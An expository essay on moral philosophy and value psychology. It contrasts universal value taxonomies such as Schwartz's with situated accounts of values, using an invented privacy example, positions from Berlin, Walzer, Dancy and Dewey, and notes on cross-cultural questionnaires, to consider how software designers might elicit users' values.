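# Universal or Situated Moral Values, and How to Elicit Them from Users

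## What the disagreement is about

Human values are the things people treat as important in themselves, such as honesty, safety, family or freedom, and use to judge actions, people and outcomes. The psychologists, anthropologists, philosophers and technology designers who study values disagree about how they work. Some hold that values fall into a few categories found in every society, and that people differ mainly in how they rank them. The best-known example is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes ten broad values. Others hold that a value gets its meaning and weight from a particular setting and the relationships in it, and that a standard list therefore leaves out much of what a person cares about. The anthropologist Arthur Kleinman called these settings "local moral worlds".

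Software designers came to care about users' values because programs increasingly act on their own in matters where users have moral views. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti, 2025) describes a growing call to build human values into software, which means finding out what users value while a design is still easy to change. Most existing methods for finding this out start from a ready-made list of values.

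### The terms

A *value taxonomy* is a fixed list of value categories meant to apply to everyone. A person's *value priorities* are the relative importance they give to each category. A *situated value* is one whose meaning and weight depend on the setting, relationships and history in which it comes up.

Some definitions of values rule out the situated view. Schwartz (2022) lists six features of values, one of which is that they "transcend specific actions and situations". The European Social Survey (2023) uses the same list and gives obedience and honesty as examples, which may matter at work, in sport or in politics, with family or with strangers. If values must transcend situations, then something that matters to a woman only in dealings with her sister is not a value, and the situated view is false by definition. The definition in the opening sentence above doesn't include this requirement,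 so it leaves the question open.

Norms are narrower than values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines them as a community's informal rules about which conduct is fitting, permitted, obligatory or banned in a given situation. They don't have to be written down, and they cover small matters, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, as well as theft and broken promises. A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another, and a *moral judgment* is a verdict that a particular act, person or choice is right, wrong, better or worse. For example, a nurse may value honesty, follow a hospital norm against discussing patients in the corridor, prefer to give bad news in the morning, and judge that a colleague who lied to a patient did wrong.

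Preferences are easier to observe than values, but inferring values from them requires caution. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone, with no reference to the mind, but economists have largely not followed him. Values are even harder than preferences to infer from choices, since a preference may rest on several values or on none.

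*Elicitation* is any procedure for finding out what someone values, from a questionnaire to a conversation or a game. The word suggests that the values already exist. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls it "an article of faith" among people who study judgment that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out without bias. The alternative is *preference construction*, in which a person forms the preference while answering.

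### Four questions that often run together

Writers who argue over "universal values" may have any of these in mind:

1. Do the same kinds of value occur in all societies?
2. Is one morality correct for everyone?
3. Are a single person's values steady, or do they take shape in situations?
4. Is a fixed list an adequate record of what a person values?

Whether societies agree on a value is plainly a different question from whether the value is right. If every society prized revenge, it would still be an open question whether revenge is right. Nor does disagreement show that there is no right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates descriptive relativism, the claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, from metaethical relativism, the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to some group. Philosophers generally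 accept that the first does not directly entail the second, since people might in principle resolve their disagreements by reasoning. *Democracy as a Universal Value*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1999), defines a universal value without requiring agreement, as one that people anywhere may have reason to see as valuable. On this account, when Gandhi argued that non-violence was a universal value, he meant that everyone had good reason to prize it, not that everyone already lived by it.

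Whether people everywhere share the same values depends partly on how specifically those values are defined. Warriors and pacifists both value courage if it means facing difficulty for the sake of some good, though they would call very different acts brave. If courage means facing death in battle, they agree on what it is but disagree about whether it deserves admiration. A researcher can therefore find agreement or disagreement between the same two groups by choosing the definition. Differences in conduct don't reliably show differences in values either, because societies may act on the same value differently under different conditions. In *Descriptive relativism* (1998), the philosopher David Wong reports the relativist reply that this explanation works for some disputes, but not for those over eating animals, the moral status of the foetus, or sacrificing one innocent person to save a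 hundred.

Even if the categories are the same everywhere, that would tell us little about what any one person will do. Sen retells an exchange in which a governor boasts to Confucius of a man of such integrity that he denounced his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that among his people fathers and sons cover up for each other, and that there is integrity in that. Both men prize integrity but disagree about what it requires. One person's behaviour can also vary from case to case. A woman who shares every category with her neighbours may report a stranger's tax fraud, stay silent about a colleague's and confront her brother in private about his, and her neighbours may be unable to guess what she will do about a cousin. Conversely, a person can act consistently on a value that few others share, as a hermit might if he lived for sixty years by a value that no other society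 recognises and never wavered from it.

How steadily people hold a value has no direct bearing on whether it is correct either. Someone can believe that lying is wrong for everyone, everywhere, and also that most people's commitment to honesty depends on who they are with. The philosophers Marianne Boenink and Olya Kudina, who defend a situated account, keep the two questions separate. Their paper *Values in responsible research and innovation* (2020) leaves open whether values exist independently of human beings and addresses only how people come to know which values are at stake.

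Whether a list of values is adequate depends on what it is for. The abstract of Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports, using data from 82 countries, that individuals differ substantially in their priorities while most groups show a similar average order. A list may work well for that kind of finding but still be too coarse to guide a program acting for one user. It can also be inadequate for someone whose values never change. Privacy, for instance, is not one of Schwartz's ten values, so someone who cared about it above all else would have to be classified under a broader value such as security or self-direction.

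### An invented example

In this invented case, Ines rates privacy as "very important" on a questionnaire. She refuses when her employer asks staff to install an app that reports their location, but she shares the same location data with her sister all day. After a scammer tricks her ageing father out of some of his savings by text message, she starts reading her father's messages.

One way to understand her is as someone making trades between fixed values. Privacy means the same thing throughout, say, control over who sees personal information, and it competes each time with something else. Let privacy carry a weight of 6 in her outlook and security a weight of 5, and score what is at stake in each episode from 0 to 10. She gives up privacy, her own or her father's, whenever the security at stake times its weight exceeds the privacy at stake times its weight:

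| Episode | Privacy (weight 6) | Security (weight 5) | What Ines does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer wants her location | 8 × 6 = 48 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Refuses |
| Sister wants her location | 1 × 6 = 6 | 3 × 5 = 15 | Shares it |
| Father's messages after the scam | 4 × 6 = 24 | 9 × 5 = 45 | Reads them |

She ranks privacy above security in every row, yet she acts against privacy in two of them. Her conduct therefore does not contradict her questionnaire answer, and acting differently with different people is consistent with the fixed view. Schwartz expects such variation because, on his account, a value influences action when it is both important to the person and relevant in the context, and competing values trade off against each other.

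The alternative is that "privacy" means something different in each relationship, and that Ines and the people around her work out what it means as they go. With her employer, it is a boundary against someone who has power over her pay. Between the sisters, it may mean that neither passes on what she learns about the other, so sharing a location gives up no privacy. Ines and her father have to settle the meaning afresh. Perhaps they agree that she may open messages from unknown numbers but not from his old friends, and that she will not discuss any of it with the rest of the family. Privacy between them then means keeping strangers out while protecting his dignity, and she has not given it up for security.

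According to Boenink and Kudina, people who treat values as ready-made entities resolve conflicts by putting one value first or trading a little of one for a little of another, and they assume that the values themselves stay the same. People who treat values as the changing product of practice can also reinterpret a value to fit the situation, which may reveal options nobody had considered. In one of their examples, most doctors accept respect for patients' autonomy as a default, but that does not tell a doctor how to respect the autonomy of a Mr Smith who has come in with a minor complaint for the third week running. Boenink and Kudina take the underlying idea from the American philosopher John Dewey. JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves also draw on Dewey in *Values as hypotheses* (2015), where they argue that designers discover and affirm values in the course of acting. For Dewey, past experience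 supplies a starting position that the present case then makes specific, so values keep some continuity from one case to the next.

A reading from privacy scholarship lies between these two. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, explains privacy by norms about the flow of information. Each norm specifies the people involved (subject, sender and recipient), the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes. Patients accept that a physician may share their records with a specialist, but would be dismayed if the physician sold the records to a marketing company. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* quotes Nissenbaum's conclusion that the right to privacy is a right to "appropriate flow of personal information", rather than to secrecy or control. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) contrast this with older theories, which often treat privacy as something people either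 have or lack. On this reading, privacy always means appropriate flow for Ines, but the rules differ for her employer and her sister. Her father's messages are the hard case, because families may have no settled rule for them. I find this reading the most natural of the three for the employer and the sister, but it describes the norms of a social setting, which may differ from a person's own outlook.

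### Why one episode cannot decide

All of these accounts can explain why she read the messages. On the trade-off account, her choice shows only that the security at stake, multiplied by its weight, exceeded the same product for the competing value on one occasion. Nobody measured the stakes, so almost any pair of weights fits. Adding the other two episodes doesn't help much, because an analyst who sets the stakes after seeing the behavior can always choose stakes that fit the weights. The negotiated account is just as flexible if the analyst can invent a new meaning for each relationship.

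The act may not express a ranking of values at all. Boenink and Kudina point out that people who drive to work every day do so out of habit, without deciding each morning that comfort matters more than sustainability. The habit may have begun because there was no bus. Ines may likewise have read the messages in a panic, without thinking about privacy.

One further test is to keep the relationship the same and change the stakes, by asking whether she would still read the messages if the scammer had taken twenty euros. If her values have fixed weights, there should be an amount below which she would not, and it should be consistent with her other choices. Another test is to change the relationship instead, by asking about an elderly neighbour who lost the original sum to the same scammer. If she would leave the neighbour's messages alone, a defender of fixed values can add family duty to the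 list, and that may be right. But if every new relationship needs a new entry, the list no longer explains much about her choices.

It would also help to know whether Ines thinks anything was lost. If she traded privacy away, she should tend to regret the loss, apologise, or look for a less intrusive way, but if she reinterpreted privacy, she may sincerely deny that she invaded her father's at all. This evidence is weaker, because people make their reasons neater afterwards, and it would help to have her father's view as well. It also matters how the sisters came to share their locations, what problem this solved, and whether either could now stop without giving offence. Asking Ines the same questions a month later would show whether there is a steady pattern to explain.

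The most demanding test is prediction. An analyst could fit a trade-off model to some of a user's choices, write an account of her relationships from the same material, and see which better predicts choices that neither had drawn on, such as what she would do if her sister passed her location to her employer. The two views may well differ only in degree, since a trade-off model with separate weights for every relationship is hard to distinguish from a situated account. The useful question then is how much knowing about the relationships adds to a plain ranking.

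### Classifying a person and capturing an outlook

Ines's questionnaire score places her among people who rate privacy highly. Her colleague Tomas, also hypothetical, gives identical answers but would never open his father's messages, whatever the danger. The score classifies both of them accurately but doesn't show how they differ. Capturing a person's outlook means representing what they mean by a value, when other concerns override it and why, well enough to interpret or predict their choices. This representation is called a *moral profile*, and it may consist of scores, weights or a written account.

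De Ninno and colleagues grant that fixed categories are useful for large-scale and comparative work, but argue that designers need narrative profiles to understand individual users. Their argument is strongest for people like Ines and Tomas, who have the same scores but behave differently. But a written profile can be vivid and still wrong, and a few well-chosen weights might predict Ines's behavior better than three pages about her family.

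## Philosophical arguments for universal, relative and context-bound values

Philosophers ask whether a moral judgment can be correct for everyone, and whether a consideration such as privacy counts the same way in every case. Someone can answer yes to one question and no to the other. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, for example, thinks that a situation can require a particular response from a person whether she likes it or not, but that she doesn't need a moral principle to see what is required.

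### Universalism

Moral universalists hold that some moral judgments are true for everyone, whatever a given society accepts. Immanuel Kant's version is the most ambitious. His "categorical imperative" requires people to act only on policies that they could will everyone to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes how Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, defends it from the nature of action. Her argument is roughly this:

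1. Someone who merely follows her strongest impulse is not in control of what she does. To act as one person, she has to govern herself by principles.
2. The categorical imperative is one of the principles that make this possible.
3. So anyone who acts at all is already committed to it, in any society.

If the argument works, a sceptic cannot ask "why be moral?" from a neutral position, because asking is something an agent does. The second step is the hard one because a disciplined thief also organises his life around principles, and Korsgaard has to show that those principles fail to unify him as an agent.

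Martha Nussbaum follows Aristotle in basing universal values on human nature. People in every society have to deal with fear, bodily appetite, the sharing of resources and the management of property, and the virtues of courage, moderation, justice and generosity consist in dealing with each of these well. Critics answer that a shared problem need not have a single solution, since people have dealt with appetite in ways ranging from asceticism to hedonism. Nussbaum concedes that a virtue may sometimes have more than one correct version and that local practice may settle which one applies, which makes her universalism weaker than Kant's but more plausible.

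Neither Kant and Korsgaard's argument nor Nussbaum's supports a value taxonomy such as Schwartz's, which classifies what people say is important to them. Kant and Korsgaard are concerned with obligations, which could hold even if nobody cared about them. Nussbaum's list is more like a taxonomy, but it covers what people need in order to live well.

### Relativism and the argument from disagreement

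The American Anthropological Association declared in 1947 that moral values are relative to cultures. Philosophers usually defend this metaethical relativism by an argument from disagreement:

1. Societies disagree deeply about moral questions.
2. Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone were reasonable and knew the relevant facts.
3. If one side were correct for everyone, reason and evidence would normally favour it.
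4. So in these disagreements neither side is correct for everyone.
5. Each judgment is correct only relative to the standards of the people who make it.

Donald Davidson objected to the first step, arguing that we can't translate a foreign language without assuming that its speakers agree with us about most things. If they seemed to have a great many false beliefs about trees, we would conclude that we had mistranslated their word for "tree". Davidson thought the same was true of moral words. But moral words may be more like "funny". If speakers of another language laugh at different jokes than we do, we don't suspect that we have mistranslated their word for "funny".

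The second step matters most, and nobody has tested it, because no two societies have ever argued with all the facts and no interests at stake. Universalists blame lasting disagreements on prejudice, self-interest or factual error. Relativists reply that often none of these is evident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral relativism adds that it is unclear what would count as a conclusive argument on either side.

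The last step needs a further argument. If neither side is correct for everyone, perhaps nobody knows the answer, or perhaps moral judgments cannot be true or false. The conclusion also undermines the disagreement that the argument starts from. Suppose one society says "suicide is wrong", meaning wrong by its own code, and another says it is not wrong, meaning by its own code. Then both can be right, just as an act can be legal in one country and illegal in another, and they no longer disagree. A relativist can answer that people mistakenly believe they are talking about absolute truth and should stop, but that is a proposal to change what people mean.

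Gilbert Harman's relativism relies less on disagreement and more on motivation:

1. To tell someone that she morally ought to do something implies that she has reasons that could move her to do it.
2. Rationality alone does not give her such reasons. They depend on desires and intentions, which she may lack.
3. People are likely to share the relevant intentions only if they have implicitly agreed with one another about how to behave.
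4. So judgments of this kind apply only among people who are party to the same agreement.

Critics usually reject the first premise. Most people would say that a contented swindler ought to stop, even if nothing in him motivates him to. Agreements between unequal parties are also a problem. The weaker party may have been prudent to accept harsh terms, but it is hard to see how that gives the terms moral authority.

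David Wong's "pluralistic relativism" is more moderate and more plausible. He argues that there is more than one true morality, but that human nature rules many out. A morality has to make cooperation possible and let individuals flourish. Since most people are somewhat self-interested, any workable morality will include some form of reciprocity. It must also leave room for families and other close relationships, because people become capable agents through them. Several moralities meet these conditions, and they often share values but rank them differently. Some centre on family and community, others on individual rights. A universalist can accept nearly all of this and say it is true for everyone that both ways of life are permissible, so it isn't obvious what Wong gains by adding that the truth itself is relative.

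All forms of group relativism are hard to apply when the aim is to understand one person. If Ines belongs to a church, a profession and a country whose standards conflict, a group relativist has to say which group's standards make her moral judgments true. Making moral truth relative to each individual avoids this problem, but then it is unclear how she could ever be wrong.

### Berlin's pluralism

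Isaiah Berlin, the British philosopher and historian of ideas, rejected both relativism and the belief that all genuine values fit together. "I am not a relativist," he writes in the passage reprinted as *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), where he denies that a preference for kindness over concentration camps resembles a preference for coffee with milk. He thought the number of values a person can pursue while remaining recognisably human was finite, perhaps 26 or 74 or 122. His case for pluralism comes to this:

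1. Some things are good in themselves, and their being good does not depend on anyone's opinion. Liberty, equality, justice and mercy are examples.
2. These goods conflict. A judge who shows mercy may have to give up some justice.
3. No common scale measures how much of one is worth how much of another.
4. So there may be no single correct way to settle such a conflict, although all the values involved are genuine.

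The third premise is the controversial one. A critic may argue that if justice and mercy are both objectively good, one could also be objectively better than the other in a given case, even if nobody can tell which. Berlin found this implausible for many conflicts, but people make some of these comparisons with confidence. Almost anyone would accept a trivial injustice for the sake of a great mercy, which suggests that a rough scale exists for extreme cases, even if it fails for closer ones.

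The table of weights for Ines in the previous section assumed that her values could be measured on a common scale. On Berlin's view, an analyst could still fit such weights to her choices, but they would only describe how she chose, not what privacy was worth. Choosing differently next time would not mean she had miscalculated.

### Walzer's thick and thin morality

The political theorist Michael Walzer accepts a kind of universalism but denies that it can serve as a foundation. *Nation and Universe* (Walzer, 1989) contrasts "covering-law" universalism, on which one law and one account of the good life hold for all humanity, with a "reiterative" kind. Walzer illustrates the second with the prophet Amos, who has God remind the Israelites that he also brought the Philistines out of Caphtor and the Syrians out of Kir. Each people has its own liberation, and each liberation is good, but nothing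 suggests that all peoples must end up with the same laws.

Walzer (1994), in *Thick and Thin*, starts from television pictures of the 1989 demonstrations in Prague, where marchers carried signs that said simply "Truth" and "Justice". His reasoning runs as follows:

1. People who knew little of Czech history understood the signs at once and endorsed them. The marchers wanted an end to official lies, arbitrary arrests and party privileges.
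2. When the same marchers later designed a health service or a school system, they would draw on fuller ideas of justice that came from their own history, and they would not expect outsiders to adopt them.
3. The shared, "thin" meaning is part of these fuller, "thick" ones. It shows up separately only in a crisis, and people always express it in the language of some particular morality.
4. So there is real moral agreement across societies, but nobody can build a complete universal code on it.

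Walzer thinks morality is "thick from the beginning". In his view, philosophers get the order backwards when they assume, as they often do, that societies begin with a few common principles and elaborate them differently. He compares a hoped-for neutral moral language to Esperanto, which is much closer to European languages than to any others.

A universalist can reply that the third premise explains how people acquire their morality but doesn't settle what justifies it. People learn arithmetic in different languages, for example, but sums have the same answers everywhere. Another worry is that thick moralities protect a society from criticism. Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* reports Walzer's answer that critics inside a society can attack it radically by its own standards, for example by showing that it enforces its ideals badly.

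Walzer's example is also limited as evidence of shared values, because he says that onlookers who march in spirit with the people of Prague give "truth" and "justice" additional meanings of their own. If so, people in two places can approve of the same word for partly different reasons, and an interviewer who hears "justice" from two people can't assume they mean quite the same thing by it.

### Particularism

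Moral particularists make a more radical claim about context. Dancy, their leading defender, distinguishes two kinds of principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Under an *absolute* principle, every act of some type is wrong overall. Under a *contributory* principle, some feature always counts against an act, but the act can still be right overall. Breaking a promise, for example, might always make an act worse without always making it wrong. Absolute principles can conflict. If one forbids all lies, another requires every life-saving act, and only a lie will save a life, then one of the principles must be false. Contributory principles, which W. D. Ross defended in 1930, avoid this problem, and they are Dancy's main target.

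His argument rests on the *holism of reasons*, the thesis that a feature which is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even count the opposite way:

1. Reasons for belief behave like this. That something looks red is normally a reason to think it is red. But if someone knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to think the thing is blue.
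2. Ordinary reasons for action do too. That an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but for someone protesting against an intrusive law it may be a reason to do it.
3. Nobody has shown that moral reasons work differently.
4. So a moral feature can also change direction from case to case.
5. So moral thought does not depend on principles that give each feature a fixed direction.

In the drug example, the red appearance stops being a reason to believe that the thing is red, rather than remaining a weak reason that stronger ones outweigh. Dancy also gives a moral example. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it.

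Similarly, suppose a message to Ines's father ends with "keep this between us". If it comes from an old friend, those words are a reason for her to leave the message alone, but if it comes from an unknown number that has just asked for his bank details, they are a reason to read on, because scammers want secrecy. A model that gives each feature a single weight can't represent this, because the request for secrecy would have to count either for or against reading in both cases.

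Particularists also have names for the conditions that change a reason. For example, a remark's humour is normally a reason to make it. A receptive audience is an *enabler*, because without one the humour would be no reason. Offensiveness may be a *defeater*, which cancels the reason, and a gloomy mood that needs lifting may be an *intensifier*, which strengthens it.

#### Replies in defence of principles

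Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument and deny that particularism follows from it. The changes of direction may themselves follow a rule. Let *k* be 1 if a message asks for secrecy and 0 if it does not, and let *u* be 1 if it comes from a stranger who wants bank details and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the request for secrecy contributes this much to the case for reading the message:

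−4*k* + 10*ku*

If the message is from a friend, the result is −4, which counts against reading. If it is from the stranger, the result is +6, which counts in favour. The request doesn't always count in the same direction, as holism requires, but the formula is exact and has no exceptions. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that step 5 of Dancy's argument doesn't follow from step 4. McKeever and Ridge find a similar structure in Kant, for whom a person's happiness arguably counts in favour of an act only if it is consistent with the categorical imperative.

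Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such rule would hold only by a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness were simply non-malicious pleasure, it would be no accident that pleasure counts in some cases and not in others. They also argue that some people judge well in unfamiliar situations, which would be hard to explain unless a finite number of considerations and conditions combined in regular ways. In their view, particular pieces of moral knowledge presuppose "default" principles, on which a feature is a reason unless something interferes, while full practical wisdom presupposes exceptionless principles. Mark Schroeder objects that people gain knowledge in other fields without principles, and that even wise people may not be reliable enough to need such an elaborate explanation. The argument for default principles seems much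 stronger than the argument for a complete set of exceptionless ones.

Another way to defend principles is to make them more exact. If a promise to do something immoral gives no reason to keep it, the principle that promises give reasons can exclude immoral promises, then promises made under duress, and so on. Dancy thinks this confuses reasons with the conditions that enable them. The absence of duress allows a promise to count as a reason, but is not itself a reason to keep the promise. The longer principle therefore guarantees that there is a reason, but not everything it lists is one. Dancy seems right about what reasons are, but his point matters little for predicting what Ines will do, because a complete list of conditions would predict her choices whether or not every item on it was a reason.

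Some philosophers take intermediate positions. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Cullity defends a weak particularism, on which some considerations can count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Rebecca Stangl argues that vices always count against an act, but virtues can count for or against it, because mercy can sometimes make an act unjust.

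Brad Hooker objects to particularism on practical grounds. People who share and follow principles can predict one another, which makes it easier to cooperate, and he argues that a society of particularists would lose some of this predictability. Dancy answers that people can judge case by case and still be predictable. Research comparing fixed rules with expert judgment in other fields mostly favours the rules, which gives Hooker some support. But researchers can make these comparisons only where someone can check the outcome. They can check a prediction against what Ines did, but there is no agreed answer to what she should do, so the research is more relevant to predicting her choices than to advising her.

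Another motive for particularism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that brilliant philosophers have searched for principles for centuries without reaching wide agreement. Like the relativist's argument, this is an argument from disagreement, and it is no stronger.

### Dewey on testing values

For Dewey, the important question was how people improve their values. He distinguished *valuing*, which is liking or pursuing something, often without thought, from *evaluation*, which is asking whether it deserves to be valued. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with someone who likes ice cream and discovers that it makes her ill. She considers giving it up, taking pills or buying a lactose-free kind, imagines the results, tries the lactose-free kind and comes to want that instead. Dewey's general argument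 has this form:

1. People need value judgments when habit or impulse runs into a problem.
2. A value judgment then works as a prediction: if you act this way, you will value the results.
3. Acting on the judgment tests the prediction.
4. So experience can support a value judgment or count against it, and since circumstances change, no such judgment is final.

The standard objection to judging values by their results is that this covers only means, since a person already needs some ultimate end to know whether the results are satisfactory. Dewey replied that people do not settle their ends before they consider the means. Suppose a walker who wants to reach a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow, her balance is poor, and a hungry-looking bear is on the far side. While working out how to get to the lake, she decides that she no longer wants to go.

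Dewey applied the same idea to weights. A man usually buys cheap, durable suits and cares little about style. Now he needs a suit for interviews that could lead to a much better-paid job, and he has to decide afresh how much style matters. Dewey held that the man's old priorities cannot settle this, because they suited a different situation. If that is right, some of the weights a questionnaire is meant to measure do not exist until the person faces the choice. A critic could say that the man's deeper priority, a good income, stayed the same and explains the change.

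A more serious problem is that people can get used to bad results. Someone who learns to enjoy power over others will find that domination passes the test. Dewey thought people should also ask whether they could approve of a person with such desires, and should consider the consequences for everyone. But this answer relies on the judgment of people with "wide sympathies", which the domineering person may lack.

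### Taylor on judging one's own desires

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues that values are more than strong preferences. Harry Frankfurt had already proposed that what makes someone a person is the ability to want some desires and not others, as an addict may want to be free of a craving. According to In Due Course's *Charles Taylor*, Taylor wanted to go one step further, with the idea of *strong evaluation*. A "simple weigher" asks which of two things she wants more. A strong evaluator also asks whether a desire is noble or base, courageous or cowardly. Taylor's case can be put in four steps:

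1. People sometimes reject a desire because they think it unworthy of them, even when they could easily satisfy it.
2. To do this they need contrasting terms, such as "brave" and "cowardly", and they learn these terms from the people around them.
3. The contrasts a person relies on help make her who she is.
4. So a record of how strongly she wants various things leaves out part of what she values.

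Suppose Ines is tempted to read her father's other messages out of curiosity. She might hold back because he could find out, in which case she is weighing that risk against her curiosity. Or she might think snooping is petty and not want to be a petty daughter. A ranking of privacy against curiosity would look the same either way. A defender of weights may reply that pettiness is just one more consideration to weigh, and a heavy one. That might predict whether she snoops, but it doesn't explain why she would feel ashamed rather than merely unlucky if her father caught her.

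A better objection is that some people act decently but can't put their values into words, while others describe their values well and don't act on them. Taylor's account could therefore lead an interviewer to mistake eloquence for depth. Taylor also thinks that all human beings are strong evaluators and that respect for human life is close to universal, though the West expresses it in the language of rights, so his account does not make values purely local.

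### Two inferences that fail

To conclude that no value is correct because values vary, one needs the second premise of the argument from disagreement, because otherwise one side may be mistaken. Even with that premise, the conclusion may not follow. People may be choosing differently among several genuine goods, as Berlin would expect, or more than one way of life may be permissible. Relativists also reject the conclusion, since they think moral judgments can be correct relative to a group.

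Values can depend on context without being relative, although people often infer the second from the first. Suppose that consequences are what matter, and that polygamy has good consequences in one society and bad ones in another. Then "polygamy is right in the first society" and "polygamy is wrong in the second" can both be true for everyone. Relativism makes the further claim that the truth could differ between groups even in the same circumstances, because their fundamental standards differ. Dancy, a particularist, thinks that almost everything about a reason depends on context, but he does not think that it depends on who is judging.

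One way to tell them apart is to keep the case fixed and change the judge. If the stranger's request for secrecy gives Ines a reason to read her father's message, it should do so whether the observer is Portuguese or Japanese. The test is harder to apply when local beliefs are part of the case. If opening a parent's letters is a grave insult in one society and a normal courtesy in another, the act itself differs, so a universal rule against insulting one's parents would forbid it only in the first.

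### What the positions imply for asking people

The positions differ on what would make a person's answer about her values wrong, and on whether a principle she states about one case can guide another case.

| Position | An answer is mistaken if | Using a principle in a new case |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | It conflicts with a moral truth that holds for everyone | It applies wherever its conditions are met |
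| Relativism | It conflicts with the basic standards of the relevant group | It applies among people who share those standards |
| Berlin's pluralism | It denies a genuine value, or treats one value as always supreme | The value still counts, but its priority may change |
| Walzer | It violates the thin minimum, or misreads the speaker's own tradition | Thin prohibitions travel; thick ideals may not |
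| Particularism | It misjudges what matters in the case at hand | It suggests what to look for |
| Dewey | Acting on it has results that she rejects on reflection | It is a hypothesis to test |
| Taylor | It misdescribes what she finds worthy or unworthy | She has to ask whether the same contrast fits |

Most of these mistakes are about morality, whereas someone who wants to record Ines's outlook is looking for mistakes about what she values. The two are independent, because a person can accurately report a cruel value. Dewey and Taylor help most here, since both explain how someone can be wrong about her own values. She may find that she can't live with the results of acting on a value, or that she has described herself in terms that don't fit.

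Suppose Ines tells an interviewer, "I would never read anyone's private messages." An interviewer who treats this as an absolute principle will wrongly predict that she would leave her father's phone alone. Dancy would advise the interviewer to treat the remark as a sign that privacy may well matter in the new case, and to ask her whether it does. McKeever and Ridge would have the interviewer look for the conditions that override her default rule, in the hope that there are only a few. These approaches lead to much the same conversation at first, but they diverge after twenty or thirty cases, when either her exceptions have begun to repeat or new ones keep appearing.

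The interviewer would also need to know whom a user's principle is meant to cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism surveys experiments in which researchers describe two people who disagree about a moral question and ask participants whether at most one of them can be right. Many participants say yes, but a significant number do not. They are more likely to say yes about robbery than about abortion, and when the two people share a culture. So two users who both call privacy "very important" may mean different things. One may mean that everybody ought to respect it, and the other that she and her family do. A simple way to find out is to ask each user whether a person who disagreed would be making a mistake.

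## Questionnaires and comparisons across many societies

The argument from disagreement depends on how far societies differ, and philosophers mostly rely on examples to show this. Psychologists have tried to measure the differences, usually by asking people in many countries to rate the same statements. Schwartz's theory is a common starting point. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review from 2026, found 34 articles that measured the values in his theory and ten that used Moral Foundations Theory, a theory of moral judgment. Instead of self-ratings, other researchers have used ethnographies, reactions to short stories, or choices about whom a car should hit.

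### How Schwartz built his list

Before Schwartz, the psychologists Allport and Vernon proposed six types of human values in 1931, and Rokeach listed 36 values in 1973. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) call such lists more or less arbitrary. Schwartz wanted his own list to follow from a theory. He defines values as goals that hold across situations.

In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) traces these goals to three requirements of human survival, which are meeting biological needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive. Since everyone faces them, he expects people in all cultures to recognise the values that come from them. The argument resembles Nussbaum's case for shared virtues and has a similar weakness. The need to coordinate is a good reason to expect every society to value something like conformity, but it doesn't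 show that the list is complete or how much anyone cares about each value on it.

| Original value | Goal | Later division |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | None |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | None |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | None |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
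| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | None |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; tolerance; nature |

The divisions give seventeen values. Schwartz and his colleagues added *face* (protecting one's public image) and *humility* (recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things) to make nineteen.

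The ten values form a circle in the order of the table, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbours are compatible, so someone can pursue stimulation and hedonism on the same holiday. Values on opposite sides conflict, as stimulation does with security. Researchers infer the circle from which ratings go together:

1. For each pair of values, they calculate how strongly people's ratings of the two are correlated.
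2. A computer program draws a flat map with one point per value, placing two points closer together the more strongly their ratings are correlated.
3. The researchers check whether the order of the points around the map matches the theory.

*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) drew on 97 samples from 44 countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch collected data from 49 cultural groups, and in the pooled data all nineteen values fell in the predicted order. Taken separately, all 49 groups matched the pooled result on the first dimension of the map of values, but only 40 matched it on the second. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not match on the second dimension.

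The circle describes how ratings vary across a population, and an individual may not fit it. For example, people who rate power high tend to rate universalism low, but a trade union leader might care a lot about both.

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, arrived at the nineteen values by re-examining maps from 344 samples in 83 countries. They divided a value when its definition had distinct parts and the data also separated them. They split self-direction into thought and action but kept stimulation whole, although its definition mentions excitement, novelty and challenge. They then tested the new list on 6,059 people in ten countries. The finer categories can matter a good deal. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that they cite, people who valued the security of society tended to think that immigration had bad consequences,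 while valuing personal security did not predict people's views on those consequences.

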